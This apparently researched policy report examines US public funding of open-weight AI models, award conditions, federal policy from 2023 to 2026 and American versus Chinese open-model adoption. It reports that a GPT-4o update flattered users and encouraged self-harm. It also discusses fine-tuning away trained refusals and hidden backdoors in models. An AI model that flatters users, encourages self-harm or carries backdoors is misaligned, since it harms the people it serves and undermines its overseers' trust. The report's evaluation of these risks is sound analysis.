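# Publicly funded American open AI models and the safety conditions attached to them

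## Open weights, federal awards and release conditions

The US government helps pay for artificial intelligence models that anyone can download and run. In the largest known case, the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency for basic research, and the chipmaker Nvidia committed $152 million in August 2025 to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle. Campaigns such as the ATOM Project want more investment in such American models. Builders cannot recall a model once they have put it online for download, which raises the question of what they must show before releasing one built with public money.

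### What a release puts in public hands

A trained model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes weights as the parameters that let a model process inputs and generate outputs. Training sets their values and is expensive. The leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but anyone who has the file can skip that expense. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify.

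People often call open-weight models "open source", usually wrongly. Meta releases the weights of its Llama models and the code for running them, but it withholds the training code and attaches a restrictive licence. A fully open model is an open-weight model released with its training data, its code and the intermediate versions saved during training. Bengio and colleagues also expect a fully open model to carry no restrictions on use, so they place BLOOM, a model from the research collaboration BigScience, one step below fully open. Ai2 (2025) calls its own models "fully open" on the ground that outsiders receive everything they need to analyze them, alter them or retrain them from scratch.

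There are good reasons for the government to fund open-weight models. A hospital can run one on its own machines and keep patient records in the building. A small team can adapt one to a minority language that no company serves, and researchers can look for flaws that the developer missed. These uses and the risks of open weights both depend on the developer giving up control of the model.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model available only through its servers. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million monthly downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face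 at the time of writing. A hosting site can delete its copy, which Bengio and colleagues think deters many casual misusers, but a determined person will still find the file on another site or somebody's disk. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch to it.

Users can also remove the safeguards. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, and a user who runs the model on their own computer can leave them off. Others are refusals that the developer trained into the weights. Fine-tuning, which is brief further training on chosen examples, can remove those. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so a defender can only hope to make the work onerous. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to remove their safeguards. Fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets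 can also weaken a model's safety training unintentionally, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

A more durable defense is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues report that this can be ten times more effective against malicious fine-tuning than defenses added after training, though possibly while weakening some useful abilities. The evidence is uneven. Casper and colleagues cite one filtering method that used less than 1 percent of the computation used to train the model but threw out many harmless documents, and one attempt on gpt-oss that did not work. Full openness may weaken this defense a little further, because the few groups that could afford to retrain a large model could take the published data and code, put the missing material back and repeat the training.

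A pre-release risk evaluation tests a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards before its weights go online. For a closed model, it may be enough to test the product as customers will use it. Bengio and colleagues hold that developers of open-weight models should run those same tests, plus others that assume somebody will fine-tune the protections away. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that every step before release matters more because release is irreversible.

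### How public money reaches a model

A funder's say over those steps depends partly on the legal form of its support. Title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Money and Finance*, sorts federal awards by purpose. An agency uses a procurement contract mainly to acquire property or services for the government's direct benefit. To support a wider public purpose, it uses a grant if it does not expect "substantial involvement" in the work, and a cooperative agreement if it does. A fourth form of support, the compute allocation, provides computer time instead of money.

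A grant leaves most decisions to the recipient. Under NSF's *Grant General Conditions (GC-1)* (2026), the recipient is fully responsible for conducting the project and needs NSF's prior approval for certain changes, such as a new objective or a new lead scientist. Publishing a model as planned is not a change, so it doesn't need this approval, but withholding a model that the proposal promised to make public arguably would.

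The standard terms of a cooperative agreement give the agency fairly limited control. NSF's *Cooperative Agreement Financial & Administrative Terms and Conditions* (2024), which NSF has since revised several times, leaves overall responsibility with the recipient. The NSF program officer may join discussions, offer advice and review reports, but approves those reports only where the agreement calls for it. The officer may request additional work only within the scope of the award, and may suggest only changes that don't affect its cost or duration. The limit on cost would probably rule out an expensive, unbudgeted safety test. An agency can therefore use "substantial involvement" to control a release, but only if it writes that control into the particular award.

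Contracts give the funder the most control, a difference that Colorado State University's guidance for researchers attributes to the agency buying something. According to a University of Pittsburgh comparison, a contractor is paid based on deliverables and milestones and owes the sponsor results, while a grant holder has more freedom to adapt the project. An agency could make a satisfactory safety test one of the deliverables and withhold payment until the contractor delivers it.

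Agencies cannot ordinarily use a contract to fund a model meant for scientists everywhere, because such a model is not mainly for the government's own use. The statute does, however, let an agency decide that a contract is appropriate in a specific instance. The Defense Department's rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Distinguishing grants and cooperative agreements*, forbids officials to choose a cooperative agreement solely to get the stricter controls of a contract.

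Compute allocations require less paperwork. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot is a federal program that gives researchers free computing, data and training. According to Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, a guide for applicants, each team must send two short progress updates and a three-page final report. The program also expects teams to publish their results and release everything they produce "to the extent possible". ACCESS, which allots researchers time on shared computing systems, similarly requires private-sector users to publish in an open scientific forum and does not support proprietary work. Both programs push teams to publish, and they have little left to withhold once a team has used its computing hours.

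The Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026) sets out the order of authority for grants: the program's statute, then federal regulations, then agency guidance and the terms of the individual award. A safety requirement could be added at any of these levels, from the law that creates a program to a term that one program officer negotiates with one laboratory.

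### Four kinds of condition

Suppose an agency pays a university laboratory to build an open-weight model that helps chemists plan syntheses. The agency could attach four kinds of conditions. All examples here are invented.

The agency could require the laboratory to publish the weights, data and code within 60 days of the end of training. It could require the laboratory to test the model by fine-tuning a copy to remove its refusals, then having outside chemists measure how much that copy would help someone make a nerve agent. It could also require the laboratory to report those measurements to the agency within two weeks. Finally, it could keep the power to stop or delay release, so that the laboratory may publish nothing until the program officer has read the results and agreed in writing.

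Here, a release condition means a requirement that the builder must meet before or when the weights go online. The duty to test qualifies, but the duty to report qualifies only if the report is due before the upload, because a later report may inform the next award but cannot affect the current model.

How the conditions combine matters more than any single condition. If the laboratory must test but the agency cannot stop the release, the laboratory may get an alarming result and publish anyway. If the agency can stop the release but the laboratory does not have to test, the agency's officer has nothing on which to base a decision. A publishing deadline works against all the other conditions, because under a 60-day deadline, a team that discovers a problem on day 50 has ten days to deal with it or break the terms of its award.

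Agencies can already withhold or end a laboratory's funding, but this does not by itself forbid the laboratory to publish what it has already built. NSF's *Chapter XII*, on disputes and misconduct, allows NSF to suspend an award, which temporarily withholds support, or terminate it early when a recipient breaks the terms. Federal rules also allow an agency to terminate an award that no longer serves the program's goals or the agency's priorities. For a laboratory two years into a five-year project, the threat of losing the next payment could well be enough to delay an upload, but cutting off funding cannot bring back weights that are already online.

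In May 2026, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and 41 other agencies and departments proposed widening this power. According to the Congressional Research Service, the proposal would let agencies terminate awards whenever they judge it to be in their interest, and would add a similar power to suspend them. NSF followed with its own draft guidance. *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (Cobb, 2026) reports that NSF could replace a project's lead scientist, reduce the project's funding or end the award, including because of "changes in priorities". Congress then blocked the OMB rule through December 11 in a funding law signed on September 2, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). If the rule eventually takes effect, it will increase agencies' leverage over unfinished models but not over published ones.

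### Marginal risk

A duty to test needs some standard for the result. The usual candidate is marginal risk, the harm that a release makes possible beyond what existing models and sources already allow. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, designed a framework for assessing it, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) breaks into six steps. For the chemistry model they would go roughly like this:

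1. Specify the threat: who would misuse the model, and to do what?
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models, given textbooks and search engines.
3. List the defenses already in place, such as controls on the sale of precursor chemicals.
4. Present evidence of how much the release would add.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against that addition.
6. State the assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

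Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to dangers such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, and found existing research insufficient to determine the size of the marginal risk. The idea still caught on, and by January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that marginal risk was the right way to judge openness.

People can accept this and still disagree about nearly every release, because the answer depends on what the model is compared with. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested it on practical knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological weapons. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model, and about level with open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The release seems to add almost nothing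 compared with those Chinese models, which anyone could already download. It looks worse compared with the closed model, since it offers nearly the same ability with no company watching how people use it. The comparison with open models will often favor a publicly funded model, provided it is weaker than what is already available.

Bengio and colleagues also object that small increments add up. If each release raises some risk by 1 percent over the previous release, and funders tolerate a 1 percent increase, every release passes. After seventy releases the risk has doubled (1.01 to the power of 70 is about 2.0), though no single decision was the mistake. A funder could fix the baseline at some past date, but would then block models that add nothing to what people can download today.

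The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from November 2026, notes that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. It argues that these models need a different margin of safety because most deployment-side protections are lost when the weights are released. An agency that wanted to include a risk threshold in an award today would have to define its own.

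### What outsiders can read

NSF posts its standard award terms online, with the latest editions dated July 31, 2026, and each recipient's award notice identifies which terms apply. Some types of project have additional public terms. For example, NSF's *Cooperative Agreement Modifications and Supplemental Financial & Administrative Terms and Conditions* (2026) generally requires builders of mid-scale research infrastructure to get written approval for contracts above $250,000.

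Agencies usually do not publish the terms written for a particular project, the proposal or the project plan, which are where a requirement to test a model would most likely appear. If NSF's standard terms contain no such requirement, then NSF does not impose one on every award. A given award may still include one, because the award notice can add to the standard terms or override them.

Recipients occasionally post the whole agreement. NSF's (2011) agreement with the University of Florida, for a $10 million project to digitize biological collections, shows how much the project-specific part can cover. NSF had to approve the members of the project's outside advisory board. The university had to give NSF quarterly reports for the first two years, a written summary of its computer security and, within 60 days, an agreement with its partners on patents and publication. The advisory board and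 the quarterly reports were not in NSF's general terms.

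## Federal policy on open weights from 2023 to the AI Action Plan

In 2023 the White House asked for a study of the risks and benefits of open weights, and by July 2025 it was promoting them. Its main public statements on the subject do not require any agency to test the open models that the agency funds.

### The 2023 reporting rule

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on October 30, 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to require companies to report on "dual-use foundation models". To meet the definition, a model had to have broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses. It also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easily modified to do so. The order's examples of such tasks included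 helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons and automating cyberattacks. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

Companies had to tell the government their training plans, who held the model weights, and how the weights were protected. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Until the government issued guidance on these tests, companies had to share only the results of tests they had already run on dangers such as biological weapons and self-replication.

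The rule required companies to report, but it gave no official the power to stop a company with alarming results from publishing its weights. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helped write Ai2's advice to the White House on AI policy, remembers the order as stricter. In his July 2025 Interconnects post, *The White House's plan for open models & AI research*, he describes it as grouping open models with others "needing pre-release testing" above a certain size.

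The size limit was 10^26 operations of training compute, the total arithmetic used to train a model. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly one-sixteenth of the limit, so its developer would have had nothing to report. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the limit was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

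The rule on models also applied only to "companies". A neighboring rule on large computing clusters applied to companies, individuals and "other organizations", so a university or a nonprofit such as Ai2 could have argued that the model rule did not cover it. Most publicly funded models would probably have been too small for the rule to cover anyway.

The order also required agencies to review their own data for the risk that publishing it could help someone develop weapons, including by training an AI system on it. It told NSF to start the NAIRR pilot but did not set up a comparable review for models that researchers might build with public money or computing time.

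The order's provisions on open weights mainly called for advice. They noted "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks" and gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report to the president.

### The Commerce Department's study

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, asked for public comments in February 2024 and received 332. It also held two public events and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that July.

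The NTIA study weighed risks and benefits for public safety, geopolitics, society, and competition and research. It found that open models let groups with less money take part in AI research, reduce the market power of a few large developers, and allow people to use AI without sending their data to anyone else. The same models could harm national security, privacy or civil rights, whether through deliberate misuse or because nobody was clearly accountable for them. NTIA also described how completely a developer can give up control, as when Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7b through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party can control it.

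NTIA assessed these dangers as marginal risks, meaning the risks open models add compared with alternatives such as closed models and models too small to meet the order's definition. It did so partly for fairness, to avoid restricting open models more tightly than other systems that pose similar risks.

NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. In its fact sheet (2024), it advised the government to monitor risks but not restrict the weights of existing models for now. In its *Recommendations*, NTIA argued that a ban would also make the missing evidence harder to gather, because researchers and regulators would have fewer models to study.

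Under the monitoring NTIA envisioned, the government would keep a list of specific risks, including unlikely ones. For each risk, it would choose indicators to track, a threshold for each indicator, and a set of possible responses if the indicator crossed the threshold. An agency worried about pathogens might track how well the best closed models troubleshoot laboratory work and decide in advance what score would trigger action.

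Officials can get early notice of new risks by watching closed models, which tend to gain new abilities before open ones. NTIA called the delay before open models catch up the "policymaking runway". If a closed model acquires a dangerous ability in January and an open model matches it in October, officials have nine months to notice, agree on a response and put it into force. A restriction imposed after October can do much less, because people already have the weights. NTIA therefore wanted the government to encourage audits of certain closed models, and to require them where it had the legal authority.

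NTIA came close to recommending a release condition when it advised the government to set criteria for which models should be tested before developers make their weights widely available, and to publish the test results as far as possible. It did not specify who would run the tests or how a bad result would affect the release.

The study also gave reasons not to base such criteria on size alone. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, was too small to meet the executive order's definition but outperformed the older Llama 2 70B, which met it, on several benchmarks. Some biological design tools have only hundreds of millions of parameters. NTIA accepted training compute as a first filter but wanted officials to also consider a model's training data, capabilities and number of users.

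If monitoring revealed a serious problem, NTIA's options ranged from limiting access to vetted researchers to stopping public release altogether, and it also mentioned licensing before release. The marginal risks would have to "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits to justify such restrictions. NTIA preferred other measures when they would work better, such as restricting the physical materials needed to build a weapon.

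The case for waiting depended on monitoring, and NTIA acknowledged that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them. It also said that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after someone had built or released the dangerous model. Because nobody can recall open weights after release, the first clear evidence could come when it is too late to withdraw the model.

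### What became of the monitoring

President Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, less than six months after NTIA published its study, according to a note to the U.S. Code reproduced by CustomsMobile. That removed the basis for the reporting rule. A second order that month, Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025), directed the president's advisers to write an AI action plan and to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order. NTIA wrote its study under the 2023 order, so the review presumably covered it.

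No agency appears to have published the list of risks, indicators and thresholds that NTIA recommended. More than two years after the study, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* still found no thresholds specific to open-weight models. The government still tests advanced models, but without the link NTIA wanted between test results and decisions about open weights.

### The Action Plan's two passages

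The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy in an online policy archive, supports open models for practical reasons much like NTIA's, with more emphasis on academics, who often need weights and training data for rigorous experiments. It also calls for America to have "leading open models founded on American values" because open models could become global standards.

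Five recommended actions follow:

- improve the market for computing power, so that startups and academics can buy large amounts without signing long contracts;
- work with technology companies to give researchers more computing, models and data through the NAIRR pilot;
- prepare the NAIRR for permanent operation;
- publish a new national strategy for AI research and development;
- have NTIA bring people together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.

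The last item assigned NTIA to help spread open models, a large shift from a year earlier, when the agency had proposed a system for monitoring them. The passage does not mention any risk from open weights or any test. It also does not direct anyone to fund a particular model or specify a sum of money.

Lambert welcomed the plan as a clear signal to invest more in open models, but cautioned that the executive branch has limited means to distribute money and make rules. Lambert also saw a gap between the recommended actions and the stated goal. The NAIRR divides computing among many researchers, which helps them study models but leaves too little in any one place to train a leading model.

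National security testing appears much later in the AI Action Plan, in the part on international diplomacy and security. The plan warns that the most powerful AI systems might soon pose new risks involving cyberattacks and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluate frontier systems for these risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers". CAISI would also look for hidden backdoors and other malicious behavior in AI systems from adversary countries.

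Neither passage refers to the other. The testing passage could cover an open-weight model at the frontier, since it is not limited to closed models, but testing would depend on the developer's cooperation. It probably would not cover a publicly funded model some way behind the frontier. It also attaches no consequence to a bad result, so a developer could still release a model that did badly in CAISI's evaluation.

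The AI Action Plan expects tests of American frontier models to show what capabilities foreign adversaries will soon have, much as NTIA expected tests of closed models to show what open models would soon be able to do. The plan could easily have used CAISI's results for both purposes, but it uses them only to anticipate adversaries' capabilities.

### Did the plan decline to set conditions?

These passages might suggest that the White House declined to put safety conditions on open models, which could mean that it explicitly refused, left the decision to someone else, or did not address the matter. An explicit refusal would discourage an agency such as NSF from adding a testing requirement to an award, whereas an omission would leave the agency as free to add one as before.

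In the AI Action Plan, the administration called the decision of whether and how to release a model "fundamentally up to the developer". This is the best evidence for a refusal to require safety testing, since "how" could well include how much testing to do first. As a statement about regulation, it is close to a refusal, because the administration did not intend to make developers release their models or keep them closed. But the statement covers all developers, most of whom receive no federal award. A laboratory that accepts public money also accepts terms that other developers do not face, and it can turn the money down. In the same sentence, the administration promised a "supportive environment for open models", which is compatible with paying for a safety test.

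There is less evidence that the White House delegated the question. CAISI was told to evaluate frontier models, but not to advise funding agencies or decide which weights are safe to publish. The plan tells the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, to publish guidelines that help federal agencies evaluate AI systems for their own "missions and operations". NSF could use those guidelines to write a testing requirement, but they appear to be meant to help agencies check the AI they use themselves.

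The AI Action Plan does not attach safety conditions to federal funding for open models, although its drafters proposed using funding to change behavior elsewhere in the document, including for safety. They wanted federally funded researchers to disclose certain datasets that AI models use in their research, and agencies to consider a state's AI regulations when awarding AI-related funds. They also proposed a screening rule for institutions that order synthetic DNA with federal research money. It is unclear how much to read into the omission for open models.

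The AI Action Plan's passage on open models dealt mostly with access to computing and with adoption. It did not create an award that could carry conditions, and the NSF and Nvidia commitment to Ai2 came the following month. The published text does not show whether the drafters rejected a testing requirement or never considered one, so it is more accurate to write that the plan "did not set" conditions than that it "declined" to.

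### Voluntary testing in 2026

The White House returned to testing AI models before release when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs security agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft would have asked for up to 90 days, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *Trump Signs AI Model Executive Order*, which summarizes *Wall Street Journal* reporting.

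The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing, publishing or releasing a model. This is the clearest limit that the administration has put in writing, and it rules out using the order as the legal basis for a general approval system for open or closed models.

The clause probably does not rule out a safety condition in an award. It limits how officials may read one section of one order, and another clause preserves agencies' powers under existing law. An agency that asks a grant recipient to test a model is setting terms for its own funding, and other developers can still publish without permission. But an official who wanted to avoid the condition could cite the clause as a sign of what the White House prefers, and in practice that might be enough to keep the condition out.

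The text of the order does not distinguish between open and closed models, but the framework that followed does. Officials described the framework to AI companies on August 4. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), a *Wall Street Journal* article citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the framework exempted open models from American companies. Only developers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities would be expected to submit them for testing. Exempt open models might still face review later if their abilities jumped, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua that drew on American coverage.

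Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. It was still unpublished as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore cannot check how the framework defines an open model, or what jump in ability would end the exemption.

If the reporting is right, the administration considered including open weights in a voluntary program about hacking and left them out, which is the nearest it has come to a decision against testing them. The decision applies only to that program, so an agency could still require tests in its awards without contradicting it.

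The exemption seems to conflict with the advice of Bengio and colleagues that open models need more testing before release than closed ones. A reasonable argument for the exemption is that while American open models remain weaker than the closed models the government tests, officials already know roughly what the open ones can do, so a separate review would add little. That argument holds only if somebody keeps measuring the gap, the task NTIA set out in 2024.

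Official support for open models has also become less visible since the Action Plan. In August 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued a national security strategy that names 15 critical technology areas. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) found that the strategy lists AI, with 12 subfields, but never mentions open weights in its 24 pages. The strategy's lists are not meant to be complete, and Stan expected an AI plan that OSTP still had to produce to settle the question.

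The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that these models lower the cost of AI across many industries, as Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* on December 2.

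## The ATOM Project's case for American open models, 2025 and 2026

The ATOM Project, a campaign for investment in American open models, began as a blog post. On July 4, 2025, Nathan Lambert, then a researcher at Ai2, published *The American DeepSeek Project* in his newsletter, Interconnects. He called for an "American DeepSeek," after the Chinese company he credits with the first permissively licensed open model at the frontier of performance since ChatGPT.

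Lambert wanted a fully open model at the scale of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 within two years, with the data and code published so that others could learn to train such models. It only had to match the abilities of the leading models of 2025, not those of the best closed models of 2027. Lambert hoped this would bring researchers back to American or Western tools and give companies an alternative to building their products on closed models.

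A month later Lambert relaunched the idea as the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models) with a longer essay on Interconnects, *Towards American Truly Open Models*. He called the project a "community movement" and wrote that he was not raising money or starting an organization. Supporters could sign their names on a website.

The ATOM Project is a campaign, not a federal program, and it does not build models. Some press coverage, including a summary on the technology news site Slashdot, described it as aiming to create an American AI lab. The essay did recommend that the country maintain "at least one lab" for large open models, but Lambert was asking others to fund and run it.

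By December 2025 the ATOM Project's website listed 15 notable signatories, including Hugging Face chief executive Clement Delangue, Stanford professors Christopher Manning and Percy Liang, venture capitalist Bill Gurley, and Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. Ali Farhadi, then chief executive of Ai2, and Oleksii Kuchaiev, a research director at Nvidia, also signed. NSF and Nvidia committed their $152 million to Ai2 in the month the campaign began. A federal award of that size takes months to review, so the campaign probably did not cause it. Still, some signatories worked for organizations that stood to gain from the investment they called for.

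### From lost lead to dependence

Lambert begins by comparing the performance of American and Chinese open models. In July 2024, Meta's Llama 3 outperformed every open Chinese model. By August 4, 2025, Chinese organizations had made the top ten open models on LMArena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers, and the top three in the rankings of Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many benchmarks into one score.

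Users were also moving toward Chinese models. American and Chinese models each had around 300 million downloads from Hugging Face by August 2025, but the Chinese total was growing faster. The shift was clearer in derivatives, new models made by fine-tuning existing ones. More than 40 percent of the new language models on Hugging Face each month were derived from Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family. Llama's share had fallen from nearly 50 percent in the fall of 2024 to 15 percent.

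Lambert thinks this matters because researchers do much of their work on models they can download and alter. His example is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model practices on problems whose answers a computer can check. It was one of the most active research areas of 2025, and researchers mostly used Qwen for it because Qwen was good at mathematics and code. American scientists were studying a model that was built abroad and that no one in their country fully understood. Google published the Transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and its rivals, and Lambert expects the next idea of that importance to come from work on whichever models researchers use every day.

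Companies also build on open models. Lambert argues that if the best ones are Chinese, American businesses will form habits that are hard to break. The dangers he lists are hidden backdoors, insecure code, censored answers, and the possibility that cheap Chinese models will undercut American developers, as subsidized exports have undercut other industries.

The evidence of dependence on Chinese models is stronger than the evidence that it has done harm. In the July post on Interconnects, Lambert conceded that Chinese models were very unlikely to sabotage code or misuse tools in the near future, though nobody could ever prove they would not. The case for urgency relies more on research leadership than on any known attack.

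Lambert blamed the lost lead on America's reliance on Meta, which he compared to a single runner racing against five Chinese ones. But in a list added later, in November 2025, the ATOM Project counted roughly 20 American labs releasing high-quality models, about the same number as in China. Many of the American labs released smaller models under more restrictive licenses. By this account, the country had plenty of labs but too few large models that anyone could use freely.

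### Chips, money and who would pay

The ATOM Project proposes concentrating computing power in a few labs. Lambert estimated that a lab needs at least 10,000 leading chips, such as Nvidia's H100, to train a large model while running experiments. Teams of fifty to a few hundred people typically built the leading open models of 2025, which had from 200 billion to more than 600 billion parameters. A lab with 10,000 such chips could also produce a range of smaller models, including some that run on a phone.

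He opposed dividing the chips among many projects, the way the NAIRR divides its computing time. He wanted "targeted interventions" that would deliver frontier open models within 6 to 12 months. The essay's headline recommendation was for at least one lab. The website later changed this to "multiple labs", although the text had proposed several centers from the start.

In July Lambert put the cost of his original goal at $100 million to $500 million over two years, mostly for computing. According to Slashdot, he later estimated that access to 10,000 chips alone would cost at least $100 million. Three such labs would need at least $300 million before paying any staff. The NSF and Nvidia commitment to Ai2 falls within the July range but would pay for only one such lab. Lambert said the often quoted figure of $5 million for DeepSeek V3 was misleading as a guide to the full cost of developing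 a model.

Lambert named private companies, philanthropies and government agencies as possible funders but did not suggest how much each should give. He argued more directly for public funding in an interview that July. TBPN Digest's summary of the interview, *Nathan Lambert* (2025), describes public spending on computing as cheap insurance against Chinese dominance of AI. Company funding alone would meet the essay's goal, so the essay argues for American open models but only conditionally for public money.

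### The ATOM Report

In April 2026, Lambert and Florian Brand published much fuller data in *The ATOM Report*, which tracked about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT. They excluded image generators and other models that do not produce text, and assigned each model to a region by its developer's headquarters.

Most of the data came from Hugging Face, which supplied monthly download figures for six major developers from November 2023 to July 2025. After that, Lambert and Brand collected daily totals for all public models themselves. They counted derivatives using the tags that name a model's parent. They took further evidence of use from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. To compare quality, they used Artificial Analysis and Arena (formerly LMArena).

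They found that Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025 and then pulled away:

| Developer's region | Downloads by March 2025 | Downloads by March 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion | 11.9 times |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million | 4.1 times |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 2.5 times |

Chinese models were the basis for 70 percent of new derivatives in February 2026. Their share of the text that open models processed on OpenRouter rose from 2.8 percent to 72.7 percent in the 14 months to January 2026. Their lead in quality began with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and was smaller than their lead in use. Lambert and Brand suggest that a small lead in quality can produce a large lead in use because people choosing an open model tend to pick the best one.

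Alibaba's Qwen models had 942 million downloads by March 2026, about four-fifths of the Chinese total. Without them, American models would be well ahead. But China's position does not depend entirely on Alibaba. On OpenRouter in January 2026, DeepSeek handled 31 percent of the text and the phone maker Xiaomi 27 percent.

Download counts have serious weaknesses. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files. An automated test that downloads a small model every night for a year adds 365 to the count, while a company that copies a large model to its own servers once and uses it to serve a million customers adds one. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of downloads in the sample. Hugging Face's figures also miss downloads from other sites, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope.

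Lambert and Brand acknowledge these problems but say that all the other usage data they could find show the same trend. Those data are better evidence of the trend's direction than of its size, because the derivative counts also come from Hugging Face and OpenRouter supplied figures for only the ten most used open models each month.

The small models' share of downloads also raises doubts about the campaign's remedy, because a lab does not need 10,000 chips to train a model with 4 billion parameters. A cheaper program to build good small models might win back a fair amount of everyday use. The case for huge clusters is stronger for frontier research, where downloads are a poor measure of influence.

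To compare models more fairly, Lambert and Brand devised a Relative Adoption Metric, which divides a model's downloads at a given age by those of the tenth-ranked model of similar size at the same age. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B scored 8.9 because it had 751,000 downloads after 14 days, when the tenth-ranked model had about 84,000. Americans who release a strong large model can evidently still find users for it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 20.3 after 180 days, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super scored 19.4 after 14 days, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1.

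Models from Ai2, the main recipient of public money, had 14.8 million downloads by late March 2026, about half of Nvidia's 30.7 million. Download counts may be the wrong measure for Ai2, because its data and code are useful to people who never run the finished model.

### The gap in December 2026

In early December 2026, the best American open-weight model was about six months behind the best public closed model and about three months behind the best Chinese open model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open model's score on an Artificial Analysis index and looked for the first day a public closed model had scored as high.

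Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1, scored 323. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached that level 177 days before December 3. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, which put it 93 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Raschka, who signed the ATOM statement, notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the gap to the true frontier could be larger.

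Other measures give similar results for open models as a whole. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The size of the gap depends on the benchmark, however. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. If that pattern still holds, public tests understate how far open models are behind the frontier.

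Lambert (2026), in *Podcast #21*, called Ergo the best American open-weight model in a while. Companies released several other American open-weight models that fall, including Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small and Nvidia's Nemotron 4 Super. These releases weaken the argument that the country needs public money to get strong open-weight models at all, but they may not continue. Meta was the main American developer of open models until it went quiet after Llama 4, and Lambert wondered whether the new releases were "transient".

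Ergo also falls short of what the campaign asked for. Amazon's license requires some users to share revenue and comply with an acceptable-use policy, whereas the ATOM essay called for permissive licenses and, ideally, published training data. Public funding could still help produce more open models, since a company that wants to earn money from a model has less reason to release everything needed to copy it.

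### Misuse, testing and release

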